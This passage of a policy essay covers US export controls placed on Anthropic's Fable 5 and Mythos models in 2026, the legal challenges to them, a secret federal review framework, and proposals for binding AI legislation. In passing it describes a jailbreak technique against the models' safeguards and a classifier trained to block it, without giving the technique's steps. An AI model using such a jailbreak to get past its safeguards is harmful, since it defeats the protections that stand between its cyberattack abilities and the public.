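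Anthropic argued that this was no reason to recall a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome, but other researchers could repeat it fairly easily if they had Amazon's report.

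The government disagreed about the risk. Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied that the department had acted on a phone call. S&P Global reports that he told an interviewer the department had relied on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When pressed, he said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models.

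The letter did not name Mythos Preview, and at least some Project Glasswing partners kept access to it. The industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that it still had access, according to Techzine. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, yet it stayed in use while the public lost a model with safeguards designed to block that ability. Anthropic had also invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing, but told the agency that week that it could no longer have access.

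### Why the government lifted the controls

Lutnick relaxed the restriction on 26 June with a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline.

By then, Anthropic was training a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the models had to stay offline for so long, though the researchers may have reached that view only at the end.

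On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he cited a new evaluation of the risk and several promises from Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

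No statute required Anthropic to make these promises, but it could lose the right to sell its best models abroad if it broke them. That makes them unlike almost any other promises in the industry. They are also hard for outsiders to monitor, because "work with the government on release protocols" could mean anything from telling it about a release to letting it veto one.

### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

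Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said the letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This helps explain how Commerce could act within days of the models' release.

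The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no precedent for using those grounds to cover every foreign person, though lawyers could easily see why a foreign spy agency might want Mythos.

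It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Canada who sends a question to Anthropic's servers gets an answer but never receives the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau issued opinions that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no technology was transferred. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate such access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now.

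Commerce could reply that access to a model slowly transfers the technology, because a customer who asks enough questions can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The export rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

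An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so a court may never rule on whether it was legal. Another developer that receives such a letter would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between obeying an order of doubtful legality and defying the government while its lawyers challenge the order.

### The framework that the public cannot read

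The government and the developers completed the voluntary framework in August. Officials presented it at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

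According to those people, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) adds that officials asked for models nearly ready to launch, not early versions. During the review of up to 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log access to it. Even the company's own employees would reportedly have limited access.

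The limit on staff access may be the most useful part, because most other measures let a company use a model internally while waiting to sell it. But if companies submit only nearly finished models, their staff will probably have been using them for months already.

Open-weight models fall outside the framework, which apparently states explicitly that nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them. This exclusion is practical, since nobody can recall published weights, but it leaves out the models that would give an attacker the most freedom. A developer in Beijing also has little reason to seek the American government's approval. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

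The word "voluntary" is a little misleading for American developers, because they have a reason to comply with government requests. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The White House had asked for this restriction, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied, but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". No law required it to agree, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor, and refusing would have been a considerable risk.

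### How the safeguards compare

The table compares the main voluntary measures with the government's. The reversal column shows whether the company could end each measure unilaterally.

| Safeguard | Can it stop a release? | Who decides? | Can the company reverse it? | Does it cover internal use? | Does it cover rivals? | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Yes | The company | Yes | No | No | Yes, since April 2026 for Mythos |
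| Safety framework | Sometimes | The company | Yes, by amending it | In part | No | Yes, mostly to require safeguards |
| Pause in training or release | Yes | The company | Yes | Some pauses do | No | Yes, several times since August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | No, but they can publish objections | The company, after hearing the evaluator | Yes | Yes, at Anthropic | Only companies that invite them | Yes, since October 2026 |
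| Federal review framework | No | The developer decides whether to submit a model | Yes, by not taking part | Reportedly, during the review | Only closed models whose developers take part | Hard to tell, since the terms are secret |
| Export control directive | Yes, for foreign nationals | Commerce Department | No | Yes, for foreign staff | One company at a time | Yes, for 18 days in June 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it can penalise a broken framework | Attorney general and courts | No, though it can rewrite its framework | Yes | Large frontier developers | No penalty publicly known |
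| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | European Commission | No | Less clearly | Developers selling in the EU | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

The June directive had all the qualities that make restricted access look concrete. It named two models, took effect the same evening and was visible to every customer, and the government actually used it. Anthropic also could not end it without the government's consent, which is not true of any voluntary measure. The claim that voluntary measures are the most concrete safeguards is therefore wrong if it means that only companies have kept a frontier model from the public.

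A weaker version of the claim is still true. In early December, Anthropic's own measures were still the main routine limit on dangerous uses of these models by American customers. Its restrictions on Mythos have been in force in one form or another since April, with staff who vet applicants and classifiers that screen requests every day. The directive, by contrast, lasted 18 days and rested on contested law, and the government has not turned it into a rule that applies to the next model.

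Routine work is valuable, but restricted access has the same two weaknesses as almost every other voluntary measure. The company can reverse it, and rivals need not follow. These weaknesses matter most when a company is under pressure. The laws do better on both points, but California's cannot be used to stop a release, and the European Commission has only recently gained the power to stop one in Europe. No existing safeguard provides a lawful power to stop a dangerous model while also covering internal use and all the leading developers.

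### What do the developers want made compulsory?

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes legislation that would fill much of that gap. Mynavi News and Stanton describe five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it begins using the model internally, as well as before general release. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
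2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
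4. **A limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** If a model reached a certain level of ability without safety and security to match, the authorities could stop the company from training or deploying it.

The power to block would make the biggest difference because it would take the final decision away from the company. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for using it, so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions, an understandable concern after what happened in June. He would also let states pass stricter rules in many areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the AI rules.

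These proposals would burden Anthropic less than they would some of its rivals, since it already follows a few of them in a milder form. That is a reason to check the details for self-interest, but it does not make the proposals wrong, and the power to block would also apply to Anthropic.

OpenAI also wants mandatory rules. In September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone cannot change a company's behaviour. She would add measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

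The companies disagree most about who should have the last word on a release. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared their published positions shortly before Amodei's November essay:

| Company | Proposed check before release | Could the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testing by a new agency | Yes, if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe |
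| Microsoft (2023) | A licence to deploy the model, and another for the data centre that trains it | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| OpenAI | Testing by an expanded CAISI | Not addressed |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | No general power to block |
| Meta | None; companies would share partly trained models and lend staff to the government | No |

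All five companies want to work with the government on safety, but under Google's or Meta's plan, a company determined to release a dangerous model probably still could. Google's plan comes closest to formalizing the present system, in which developers judge their own models. Meta's early sharing would at least let officials see a model before it was finished, which the August framework apparently does not do.

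Anthropic's June legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random. Random assignment would do more to prevent companies from choosing lenient evaluators than any voluntary arrangement so far.

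### Would binding rules favour the largest companies?

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that large developers can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and then shut out smaller competitors. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off.

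Rules that apply only above a certain size partly solve this problem. Under SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, for example, a startup like Argil would not need a compliance department. But a company that grew close to the threshold would have to compete with firms that had spent years learning to deal with the regulator.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Companies outside the meetings could not read the criteria, and smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His complaint applies at least as much to an informal system as to a statute, because a published law would let a small company see what it had to do and challenge a decision in court.

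Voluntary measures can favour incumbents too. Project Glasswing gave early access mostly to large organisations, and smaller security firms had no legal right to it.

Delay is the other serious objection. The June directive interrupted legitimate work worldwide, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that it hampered defensive research, according to Baran. Even a planned review takes up much of a model's short commercial life. At Fable's pace of a new version every 10 to 12 weeks, a full 30-day review before each one would have taken up 36% to 43% of the interval, and the 90 days in the May draft would have exceeded it.

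Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that delaying releases "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. If that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a month would usually be at least a twelfth to a sixth of it. Such a delay would matter, but Zuckerberg probably overstates its effect, because developers can continue their research while the government reviews a finished model. A review that also restricted internal use would slow them more. Amodei would try to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better security against theft and distillation.

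A review is worth these drawbacks only if it finds something useful. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same thing, the 18 days offline in the Amazon episode achieved little more than a classifier with more false alarms. A regulator with agreed measures of severity might have reached Anthropic's conclusion in a day or two. Anthropic has begun drafting such measures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measures would score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

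### What could Congress pass?

Stanton reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Washington. Besides its provisions on evaluators, the FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". That would be a clear change from the August framework, under which the NSA's director makes a central decision using classified tests. The narrower Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce firmer legal ground for another directive like the one in June, but would not require anyone to test a model.

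Both bills will lapse if they are not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need a good number of Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to vote with them, having "seen the consequences of their inaction".
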